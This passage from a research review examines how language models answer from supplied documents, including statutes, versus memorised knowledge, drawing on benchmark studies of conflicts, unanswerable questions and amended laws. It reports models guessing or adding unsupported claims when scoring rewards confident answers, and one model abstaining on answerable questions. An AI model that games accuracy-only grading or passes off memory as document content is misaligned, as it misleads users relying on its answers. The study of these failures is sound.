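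The probability falls proportionally less than the odds. Starting from 19 to 1, a coefficient of −0.38 lowers the odds to about 13 to 1, but the probability falls only from 95% to 93%. The effect accumulates, so for a subject with 100 times as many page views, the odds drop to about 3.3 to 1 and the probability to 77%. Gemini had the steepest coefficient, but it followed the sentence so often that the three popularity groups differed by only 1.5 points. The result also weakened when Jeripity Venkata counted answers that matched neither source.

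Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the commercial models followed it 6% to 12% of the time, and the two open models followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

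The models followed the document at very high rates, but they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the sentences contradicted a guess rather than something they had learned. Most questions were also about films, books and other creative works.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Models followed the document less fully in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026), which kept the facts constant and changed the task. The study tested GPT-5.2 and five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It first established which of several possible answers to a question each model consistently endorsed. It then supplied a passage that supported that answer, or a plausible or implausible one that contradicted it. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to rolling boulders, the plausible contradicting passage might attribute them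 to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to an alien dance party.

The contradiction hardly mattered when the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence. When they had to answer a multiple-choice question from the passage alone, all six did worse with contradicting passages, even with instructions to ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on implausible contradicting passages than on passages that agreed with its beliefs.

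That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's perfect score under a similar instruction. The models are different versions, but the tests differ more. Jeripity Venkata used a one-sentence document and asked for a name it contained. Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages, offered four options and had the model write an explanation before choosing, which gave it more opportunity to use memorised knowledge. Some of the 31 points may also reflect confusion, since a passage about an alien dance party could be harder to answer questions from, regardless of what the model remembers.

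Telling GPT-5.2 the opposite, to answer from its own knowledge, produced an even larger effect. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible. Here too, GPT-5.5 had done much better in the one-sentence test, where the prompt warned that the document might be wrong and each question had one accepted answer. Sun, Bai and Dredze chose questions on which real sources disagree, so a plausible passage probably swayed the model more easily.

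The conflict can also distort grading. Researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers, and the judge has memorised knowledge too. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less closely than the annotators agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked down a faithful answer because the advice was dangerous.

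*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, November 2026) uses texts closer to professional documents. It started with 150 advanced questions in health, economics and psychology and kept 86 that all five tested models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time, which removes the problem of guesses. Another model then wrote an encyclopedia-style text supporting a wrong answer. The tested models adopted the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others. On FaithEval, an older benchmark with openly counterfactual passages, the models adopted the document's answer in no more than half of cases.

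Only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answer would often get no warning. The prompts did not tell the models to answer from the document alone, so a model that kept the correct answer broke no instruction. These figures are therefore better evidence of what models do by default than of how often they misread documents.

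### When the user also makes a claim

Users often state what they believe when they ask a question. A tenant might write, "I know I have to send a signed letter, but does this section give a deadline?" *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on prompts in which a user, a document or both asserted a right or wrong answer.

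The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average difference was small and nearly disappeared when the assertions mentioned details of the question instead of just stating an answer. Training after pretraining strengthened the preference for documents in both model families where the researchers could compare versions.

Li, Chu and colleagues call most of the models "impressionable". The models corrected a wrong answer about 90% of the time when the document was right, but kept a right answer only 31% of the time when the document was wrong. The GPT-4o family relied most on its own answers.

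The study is broad but provides little evidence about current systems, because it covers GPT-4o, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen3, which newer models have overtaken. All questions were multiple-choice, and the assertions were short and artificial. The two datasets contain common-sense questions and school mathematics, so the "internal knowledge" being tested was often a calculation. A model that abandons a calculation it did badly without writing out the steps is in a different position from one that has memorised the old wording of a law.

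### From trivia to a statute

Recent commercial models seldom override the text outright when the document is short and the question is about one fact. The exceptions depend on how the prompt is worded, how plausible the document is and how well known the fact is. A September 2026 study from Charles University likewise found that conflict between the document and what the model learned had only a weak effect. A tenant who pastes in one sentence and asks what form it requires will probably get the right answer.

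A long statute differs from these tests in ways that mostly make the task harder. An amended law looks more like a passage with a swapped name than a newly written argument. The 2025 change to section 574b left most of the familiar wording in place, and that wording may still make the old term a more likely answer, as "Washington Monument" did for Washington. Unlike the London passage, however, the amended section makes sense, so models may accept it more readily.

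The old rule may also be in the prompt. A search system can return the current section together with a commentary from 2023, and a consolidated statute may include a note on its earlier wording. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, one passage supporting the memorised answer was enough to make models return to it in many cases. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a similar result from Kortukov and colleagues (2024), who used real documents. Models were more likely to keep a wrong memorised answer if it appeared anywhere in the text, even as a distraction. The same work also found that models corrected themselves more reliably with real documents than artificial tests had suggested.

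Legal answers often depend on several provisions. Section 574b, for example, depends on the definition in section 126b. When Xie and colleagues split the evidence for one answer into separate facts and left the evidence for the other whole, ChatGPT switched to the answer with intact evidence in 38.2% of examples. Extra documents can also make a model less likely to use the correct one. With one correct document in the prompt, Claude Opus in *ClashEval* used it 90% of the time when its own answer was wrong. With four more documents, the figure fell to 78%, and most of the drop came from answers that matched neither the correct document nor the model's own answer.

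Longer answers create more opportunities for error. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of following its memory instead of the document on each claim. If the chances are independent, an answer with ten claims contains at least one such error about 18% of the time, because $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one wrong claim can make the next more likely. Still, a rate that looks negligible for trivia may matter in a page of legal advice.

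It is also unclear where a legal rule would fall on the popularity scale. Wikipedia page views work tolerably well for film directors, but they don't show how many law-firm pages, forum posts and textbooks repeated the signature requirement before 2025, or how many have since described the new rule. A better test would give the model amended provisions directly and compare its answers with both the old and new versions. The benchmark questions of Prior and colleagues make this possible.

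## When the document does not contain the answer

A tenant may paste in the first sentence of section 574b and ask when the objection is due. The sentence gives no deadline, so a faithful model would abstain by saying that the supplied text does not answer the question. But a model may instead give the two-month deadline from its training data.

This kind of gap-filling is harder to catch than a memorised fact that overrides the document. A user can expose a contradicted claim by finding the passage it contradicts, but exposing an added claim means reading the whole document to confirm that the claim isn't there. Few people will do that for a sixty-page contract, though it takes seconds for a single sentence. The added fact is also often true in general. When the document gives a different answer, that answer competes with the memorised one at every token. Here the attention heads that copy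 from the prompt have no deadline to copy, so the memorised one probably has little competition.

### Missing answers, missing exceptions and false premises

In the simplest case, the document covers the right subject but lacks the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A text explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is relevant enough for a search system to retrieve, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

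Questions are harder to handle when the search returns only part of the answer. Suppose it returns the two-month deadline in section 574b but not the exception for tenants whose landlord never told them about the deadline. A tenant who is a week late asks whether they can still object. "No" follows from the supplied text but may be wrong. A model that remembers the exception could mention it as an addition to the text. The system could also search again. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a system that keeps searching until it has enough text. For example, if the first documents give only the ID of a project's server, the system needs a second search to find the server's specifications.

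A question can also assume something false. If the tenant asks "Which reasons does this sentence require me to give?", the model may list hardship grounds. Even the answer "The sentence does not say which reasons" would leave the tenant believing that an objection needs reasons. The model has to say that the sentence requires none. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of models that answer from supplied passages, counts a refusal as correct only if the model identifies the right type of problem.

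Models sometimes reject premises that are true. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested RAG systems on questions about material published after a cut-off date. Without retrieval, 32.4% of responses to the unanswerable questions denied the premise, compared with 13.8% after a single search. The later material did answer these questions, so many of the denials were probably wrong. A model trained before 2025 might tell a tenant that the form of an objection under German law has not changed.

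### How Google's researchers labelled sufficient context

To study gap-filling, researchers need to know which documents lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. By this definition, the pre-2025 wording of section 574b is sufficient for a question about the form of an objection, even though it gives the old rule. A system can therefore check sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

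Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts, and the researchers tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could reproduce the labels. They asked it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including any assumptions hidden in the question, work through them and then give a verdict. With one worked example in the prompt, it agreed with the experts on 93% of the pairs. Checking only whether the text contained the known answer matched the experts' labels on 81%.

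The researchers also had five models answer the questions. The text was insufficient for 52 of them.

| Model | Wrong, text sufficient | Wrong, text insufficient | Correct, text insufficient | Abstained, text insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |
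| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |

Claude's rate of wrong answers rose more than tenfold when the text was insufficient, though with 52 questions, each one changes the rate by about two percentage points. The models' ranking also depends on whether a correct answer that the text does not support counts as a success. Joren and colleagues count it as one, which puts GPT-4o first, with 15.4% wrong. For someone who wants to know what a document contains, such answers are failures too, so GPT-4o fails on 38.5% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 26.9%.

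On larger question sets, supplying documents made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because some of the documents contained the answer. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no document and 66.1% with an insufficient one. They suggest that any context at all raises the model's confidence. The first figure covers the whole question set and the second covers only the questions with insufficient documents, so the comparison overstates the effect if those questions were harder.

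On the larger sets, the leading models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues found such answers even among questions that the models had got wrong without documents, so memorised knowledge alone does not explain them all. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases, the text provided one fact the model lacked, and the model supplied the rest from memory. For example, a passage might list the actresses in a film but not which of them had appeared in a particular sitcom.

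### FaithEval and the models of 2024

The *FaithEval* benchmark (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models released by September 2024 on three kinds of difficult text. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the context.

For the unanswerable task, GPT-4o rewrote about 2,400 passages to remove support for the answer while changing little else. One passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove alone in 2009, but gives the shares for carpooling and public transport only for 2015. The question is which of those two groups was larger in 2009. The models were told in the prompt to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 63.0%, followed by GPT-4o at 59.9%. Models that answered well from the original passages did not always abstain when the answer was missing. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 75.8% of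 the questions correctly from the original passages but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the altered ones. Accepting other phrases raised its score to 25.3%, but the list included the bare word "not", which can occur in a confident wrong answer.

In the inconsistent task, two documents gave different answers and the model had to report the conflict. Claude scored 94.4% and GPT-4o 93.2%, each over 30 points higher than on the unanswerable task. Two conflicting answers in a prompt give a model text to compare, which a missing fact does not. But not every model did better on the inconsistent task. Gemma 2 27B scored 24.9% on it and 54.8% on the unanswerable task.

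The counterfactual task is closer to the context-memory conflicts of the previous section. Each school science question came with fabricated evidence for a wrong answer, such as a passage claiming that wood floats because it is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but with one it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time.

In tests by Ming and colleagues, instructions to look out for conflicts lowered accuracy on ordinary, consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a model for legal work, uses the benchmark's unanswerable and inconsistent tasks because lawyers often have incomplete case materials or conflicting search results.

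### Tests of newer models

A score on unanswerable questions can be misleading if the answerable questions are about something else. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore gave 39 open models each question twice, once with a passage containing the answer and once with a minimally altered passage that lacked it. They counted two kinds of error, abstaining when the passage contained the answer and answering when it did not, even if the model answered correctly from memory.

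| Model | Answered without the evidence | Abstained despite the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Most models answered too often. Writing out reasoning before the answer made this worse in 10 of the 12 Qwen models tested both ways, often raising the rate of answers without evidence by 20 points or more. By contrast, FaithEval found in 2024 that asking models to explain their reasoning improved their scores on unanswerable passages. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to arrive at an unsupported answer, but the published rates are not enough to confirm that.

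Passages that contained only some of the needed facts were especially difficult. Qwen3.6 with reasoning answered without the necessary evidence 79.1% of the time on questions that required combining several facts, compared with 54.5% on questions that required only one. The passage probably still contained the other facts, so it looked like a nearly complete answer.

The same study proposes a measure of "internal knowledge leakage", the probability that a model gives the correct answer when the passage lacks it. The measure is useful, but a correct answer does not prove that the model remembered the fact. In *DeclineCraft*, without retrieval, the open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% accuracy on questions written from pages newer than its published knowledge cutoff. It may have inferred or guessed some of the correct answers.

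Results for the most capable commercial models are better, but the evidence is less direct. *EarthRecord* (2026) uses satellite images to test models on changes in land use, and accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer. That is the right answer to 12 of its questions, which each model attempted three times. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, whereas the older Gemini 3 Flash abstained in 5. A model can recall far less about a particular patch of land than about a well-known law, so these results may not carry over to statutes.

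GPT-6 Astra's perfect score also came with abstentions on questions that did have answers. When these questions required recognising something in the images, Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5. Astra declined 25 of them on every attempt, and Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

The format of a test can also change the result. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers from the options for some reading-comprehension questions. Models then chose one of the remaining options in 17% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. Adding a "none" option lowered the range to 10% to 56%, but made 10 of 11 models abstain more often when the right answer was among the options. Two Gemini models with almost identical accuracy differed by 42 points in how often they gave a false answer, so a model's score on answerable questions is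 a poor guide to how it will handle unanswerable ones.

### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame part of the problem on how researchers grade models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Since developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, they favour models that guess. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because when the search fails to find the answer, a guess still has a better chance of earning a point than "I don't know".

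The argument rests on a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is correct, and let $L$ be the penalty for a wrong answer. If abstaining scores zero, the expected score from guessing is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

With no penalty, the expected score from guessing is $p$, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. With a penalty of $L$, guessing beats abstaining only if $p > L/(1+L)$. If the model is 60% sure of the deadline, its expected score from guessing is 0.6 points under ordinary grading. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75% and the expected score falls to $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain.

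Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how scoring models only on accuracy can discourage a useful safeguard. They had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that models can adjust how readily they guess.

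The argument is plausible, but it does not show how much of the guessing comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both a lack of knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but does not separate them in an experiment. Grading by people may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident. However, Olmo 3 7B abstained on nearly half of the questions it had the evidence for, so the usual benchmarks do not push every model towards guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer wrong answers after training that rewarded "I don't know", so changing the reward does have an effect.

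Another problem with the proposed penalty for false answers is that it discourages only uncertain guesses, not confident additions to the document that happen to be true. Suppose the model is 95% sure of the two-month deadline, which the supplied sentence doesn't mention. Even with a penalty of 3, its expected score from answering is $0.95 - 3 \times 0.05 = 0.80$, so it should answer. To discourage such additions, the grader has to compare the answer with the document. "The sentence gives no deadline" then earns a full point, as "unknown" does in FaithEval, and the model can't score higher by answering from memory.

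### Interpretation and addition

A model that always abstained would never give an answer that the document doesn't support, but nobody would use it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) explains that AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones to avoid rewarding such a model.

A model also needs background knowledge to understand a document. If a contract requires notice two months before a lease ends on 31 August, the model has to know how many days June has to work out the deadline. A leave policy that mentions an employee's "spouse" doesn't normally define the word. A grader who rejected every claim that relied on such knowledge would reject almost every paraphrase.

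In the notation used earlier, a claim $c$ counts as supported if $R \models c$, where $R$ is the document. In practice the test is closer to

$$R \cup B \models c$$

where $B$ is the background knowledge that the grader allows. If $B$ contains everything the model knows, every true addition passes. If it is empty, hardly anything does.

Joren and colleagues include ordinary inferences in $B$ but not specialised knowledge. If a text says only that Ali lives in Paris, it does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it, because any reader knows without being told that no train runs from Texas to France. But "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born, even if New York is likely.

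One way to apply this is to ask whether the document could have continued differently without changing the meaning of its existing words. The first sentence of section 574b could have been followed by a one-month or three-month deadline, so a claim about two months is an addition. The leave policy could go on to include or exclude registered partners, so a claim about them also goes beyond the text, but it could not define a spouse as a colleague from the same department without giving the word a new meaning. Finding the date two months before 31 August only requires interpreting the text, while whether a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to Monday depends on another rule.

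Legal terms do not fit this division neatly, because understanding them often requires specialised knowledge. In everyday language, an email is "in writing", but under the pre-2025 version of section 574b it was not. A model that used only ordinary background knowledge would misread the sentence, so for statutes $B$ must include at least the legal definitions of the words in the text. $B$ need not include deadlines, exceptions or procedures from neighbouring provisions.

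Graders can agree on such a rule before a test, but a tenant has not agreed to one. An answer to the tenant can separate what the supplied text says from what comes from elsewhere: "The sentence you supplied requires text form but gives no deadline. Another paragraph, which you did not supply, normally sets a deadline of two months before the lease ends." The tenant then knows which part to check against the text and which part to look up.

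## Laws and policies that exist in several versions

Legislators usually amend a law in place, so the section keeps its number and most of its wording, as section 574b did in 2025. A model may therefore learn two nearly identical texts under one name. French tax law is an extreme case. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 21,040 versions of the 3,696 articles in the main tax code, almost six per article. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions. Article 219 kept its number while the standard corporate tax rate it sets fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. Search systems that rank texts by similarity struggle to tell such versions apart.

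Old versions also stay online, in commentaries, forum posts and judgments. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed, including 67.1% of the Supreme Court's decisions. A model trained on such judgments learns outdated rules from documents that were correct when written. Similar laws elsewhere can also cause errors. Many US states, for example, have enacted the same model statutes with local changes, so a language model may recall a neighbouring state's deadline.

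Statutes also give ordinary words special meanings. In one of the Thai cases, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund as an heir. Most people would call the sister an heir, but the statute's list of qualifying heirs did not include siblings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014. Since 2015 the list has included siblings. A model could get this case wrong by relying on the everyday meaning of "heir" or by applying the current law.

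### A US statute with one detail changed

*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models repeat the old wording of a statute when the prompt contains a new one. BLT stands for Basic Legal Text, and its tasks are clerical ones that a paralegal should get right almost every time. This test used the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, which is widely available online and almost certainly in the training data of every large model.

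Their program chose a subdivision of a section and changed one detail in it. If the text contained a number, the program raised or lowered the last number by 1. Otherwise, it changed the last cross-reference, for example from "(D)" to "(A)". If there was no cross-reference, it replaced the last "and" with "or" or the reverse, and if neither word appeared, it did the same with "shall" and "may". If the text had none of these, it inserted "unless otherwise provided by section 101" at the start. The prompt contained the altered section, sometimes along with other sections, and a request for the exact text of the changed subdivision.

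On 1,000 prompts designed to fit in a 4,000-token window, GPT-4-turbo returned the unamended text 44 times, Claude 2.1 did so 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times. In those cases, a lawyer who pasted in a new version of a law would have received the old one.

Most errors were of other kinds, such as returning the wrong subsection. In a smaller set of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 44 times but never gave the old text. GPT-4-turbo answered 77 correctly and gave the old text 7 times. It had scored 84 on the same task with unaltered statutes, so memorised wording could account for the whole difference. Longer prompts made the models less accurate but did not steadily increase how often they gave the old text. GPT-4o gave it 6 times in 100 when the prompts filled a 32,000-token window and once in 100 at 128,000 tokens, although its correct answers fell from 44 to 28.

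These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and 2024. Even among these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never returned the old text on the 100 short prompts, though it did so 6 times at 32,000 tokens. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 examples of the BLT tasks raised its score on altered statutes from 56 to 100. But the test measures only copying, the task that contradictions affected least in the study by Sun, Bai and Dredze. A model might copy "may" correctly and still reason as if the statute said "shall".

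For the Chinese benchmark *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had annotators from law schools rewrite 180 articles of the Criminal Law and the Civil Code. With the rewritten article in the prompt, four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters recited it word for word 32% to 51% of the time. They correctly answered 44% to 64% of multiple-choice questions about applying it, compared with 27% to 42% when the article wasn't in the prompt. The researchers had first trained two of the models on existing Chinese law to make sure they knew the old rules. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how many of the errors repeated the old rule.

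### Statutes built from nonsense words

Another approach is to use a statute that no model can have memorised. Blair-Stanek and colleagues introduced such statutes in an earlier 2023 paper, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, and reused them in BLT. A program invents pronounceable words and links them through definitions. In one example, section 5217 defines a "cleight" as any "baitisolist" or any "roussiont", then defines both of those terms with more invented words. The program can add terms to each definition or add levels of definitions, so a statute can have a few lines or thousands.

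When asked where section 5217 of an invented statute defines "roussiont", GPT-4 answered subsection (b), but the definition is in (c). No real law about roussionts exists, so the model must have lost track of its position in the text. Such errors could be common. GPT-4-turbo correctly recited only 63 of 100 requested passages from short invented statutes, compared with 84 from the US Code. GPT-4 did slightly better on the invented statutes, with 97 correct compared with 93 from the US Code.

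This is a useful comparison for real statutes, where a model that applies the wrong part of the supplied text can seem to be recalling another rule from memory. When the researchers asked GPT-3 whether a relationship fell under section 152(d)(2)(C) of the US tax code, it applied the text of (D) instead. Both were in the prompt, so the model could have made this mistake without having memorised any law.

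However, nonsense words remove the ordinary meanings that help a model follow a text, and the model has to process them as strings of unfamiliar fragments. The error rate on these invented statutes is therefore an imperfect estimate of how often a model would misread a real one. A fictional law in plain English would avoid this problem but bring back the model's expectations about what such laws usually say.

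### Law that changed after the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a law changes later, the model can get the new rule only from the prompt or a search. But parliaments often publish amendments before they take effect. The change to section 574b, for example, became law in 2024 and applied from January 2025, so it could be in the training data of a model with a cutoff in late 2024.

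Users can't rely on a model to tell them its cutoff either. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese law, quotes two replies in which DeepSeek-R1 declined to recite a statute. It gave its cutoff as October 2023 in the first and July 2024 in the second. The second reply was about a law from April 2024, before the cutoff it stated.

Prior and colleagues built their German benchmark around such changes. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare successive versions of provisions from six statutes and write questions whose answers depended on the version. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and kept 312. Of these, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. The other 197 are set in the past and require a version that no longer applies.

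Five models were tested, each in four settings. In the first, the model had no legal text, and in the second it could use web search. The other two were RAG systems with a date filter. The software reads the date of the events from the question and excludes every version of a provision not in force on that day. The model then identifies the relevant statute. One system retrieves the provisions most similar to the question, while the other has the model choose from the statute's table of contents. Both put the full text of the chosen provisions in the prompt.

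Only ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the questions about amendments after the cutoff. The table gives the share of answers that received full marks from a judge model on each criterion.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Version of the law | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no legal text | 40.0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47.0% | 16.5% | 3.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and similarity search | 83.5% | 74.8% | 49.6% |
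| ChatGPT-5.1, date filter and table of contents | 83.5% | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no legal text | 24.3% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.5% | 55.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and similarity search | 87.0% | 70.4% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, date filter and table of contents | 83.5% | 71.3% | 49.6% |

The outcomes without legal text overstate how well the models did. Many questions are about whether something was lawful or valid, so a guess is right about half the time, and neither model earned full marks for reasoning on any question. The prompt also required the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to give a set refusal if the information was insufficient. Since this setting provided no texts, strictly following the instructions meant refusing every time. Claude refused 22 of the 115 questions and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

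When the model has no legal text or search, an answer based on the old rule must come from memory. The errors that remain with the date filter are harder to explain. If the software read the date correctly, it kept the old version out of the prompt, so an answer that applies the old rule probably also comes from memory. The model may have overridden the correct provision, or the search may have missed that provision and the model answered without it. The scores do not distinguish between these cases, nor do they separate answers that apply the old rule from answers that apply the right one incompletely. The 25% to 30% of answers without full marks for the version are therefore only an upper limit on how often the model relied on memory instead of the law it was given.

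### Separating the wrong text from the wrong memory

To separate the two sources of error, Cymbler and colleagues gave models the right article and varied only its version. They tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 209 questions about French tax figures on particular dates. A program, rather than a judge model, checked each answer for the article number and the exact figure.

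On average, the models answered 3.0% of the questions correctly with no text, 2.7% with the current version of the article, and 99.1% with the version that applied on the date in question. The two low figures are largely due to the study's design, because the researchers discarded questions that any of the models could answer from memory and kept almost none whose answer still appeared in the current text. When a model takes a wrong figure from the current version, the error comes from retrieving the wrong text, not from the model's memory.

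The high figure is more informative, since it shows that models given the right version almost always used it. However, the researchers deliberately chose obscure thresholds and allowances, for which the models may have had no firmly memorised figure to use instead of the one in the text. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how models handle a rule that thousands of websites repeat. The answers were also single numbers, and copying a number is easier than applying a set of conditions.

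Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on whole legal cases. They gave 13 open models the sections that a Thai court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. A panel of three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's rubric. When the law had been amended, answers based on the current text scored 0.25 points lower on average than answers based on the old text. The gap was 0.45 points when the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and there was no gap when it had changed only the wording.

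A small edit can make a large legal difference. In a 1996 bankruptcy case, the old text protected certain buyers from "the two preceding sections". The later text mentions only section 115, so it no longer protects them from section 114, which the case depended on. The BLT program made the same kind of change when it altered cross-references.

A correct citation doesn't reveal such errors, because the section number is the same in both versions. When the rule had changed, supplying the wrong version barely affected the models' citation scores. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), seven open models named the correct legal authority in at least two-thirds of their answers. However, changing that authority changed the verdict only 43% to 50% of the time on a contract benchmark and at most 22% of the time on one built from US case law. The unchanged verdicts show that a model can name a source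 without using it, but they don't prove that the model relied on memory, since the facts alone may have suggested the verdict.

The strongest commercial models have memorized much more law than the open ones. On the Thai benchmark's November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 with no legal text and 7.78 when it could search the law in force on the date of each case. No open model scored above 3.92 without legal text. Claude Fable 5.1 also cited 6,157 sections from memory, all of which exist. Some of this may reflect the judgments, which are public and could be in the training data even though the test questions are not. The difference between 7.40 and 7.78 is too small to show whether the model used the text it found.

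### Old law, new law and web search

Memorised law can also be too new for a case. A court judging events from 2017 may have to apply the law of 2017, and a model that applies the current rule will get the case wrong. Prior and colleagues call this recency bias. One of their questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment five months later allowed police to order such samples themselves.

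ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right outcome in 35% to 50% of these historical cases without any legal text, counting only questions about a single provision. With date-filtered law, the range was 44% to 81%. With web search it was 40% to 64%, and ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search (46.9%) than without it (49.6%). A search engine tends to return the current version of a statute, which is the wrong one for these cases. On the questions about recent amendments, web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 a great deal but ChatGPT-5.1 only a little. The models decided whether to search, so some of the difference may come from how often they did.

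The evidence that the models themselves favour newer law is mixed. When Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014, scores were slightly higher for the later period, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the difference comes from the search results rather than the models' memory. Older versions may simply be harder to find online. The comparison is also indirect, because both halves require superseded law. The researchers also cite an experiment in which language models that rank search results moved passages up when someone added a more recent date without changing the content.

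Xu and colleagues found errors in the other direction. They collected all 306 Chinese national statutes in 424 versions and asked ten models to recite provisions as of a given date or to identify a provision's number from its text. The best model identified the right article 58.8% of the time. The researchers list wrong versions, often outdated ones, among the typical errors of DeepSeek-R1. When they asked it for a paragraph of the 2017 Civil Procedure Law, for example, it recited text that they traced to an earlier version. They give examples of such errors but don't report how often they occur.

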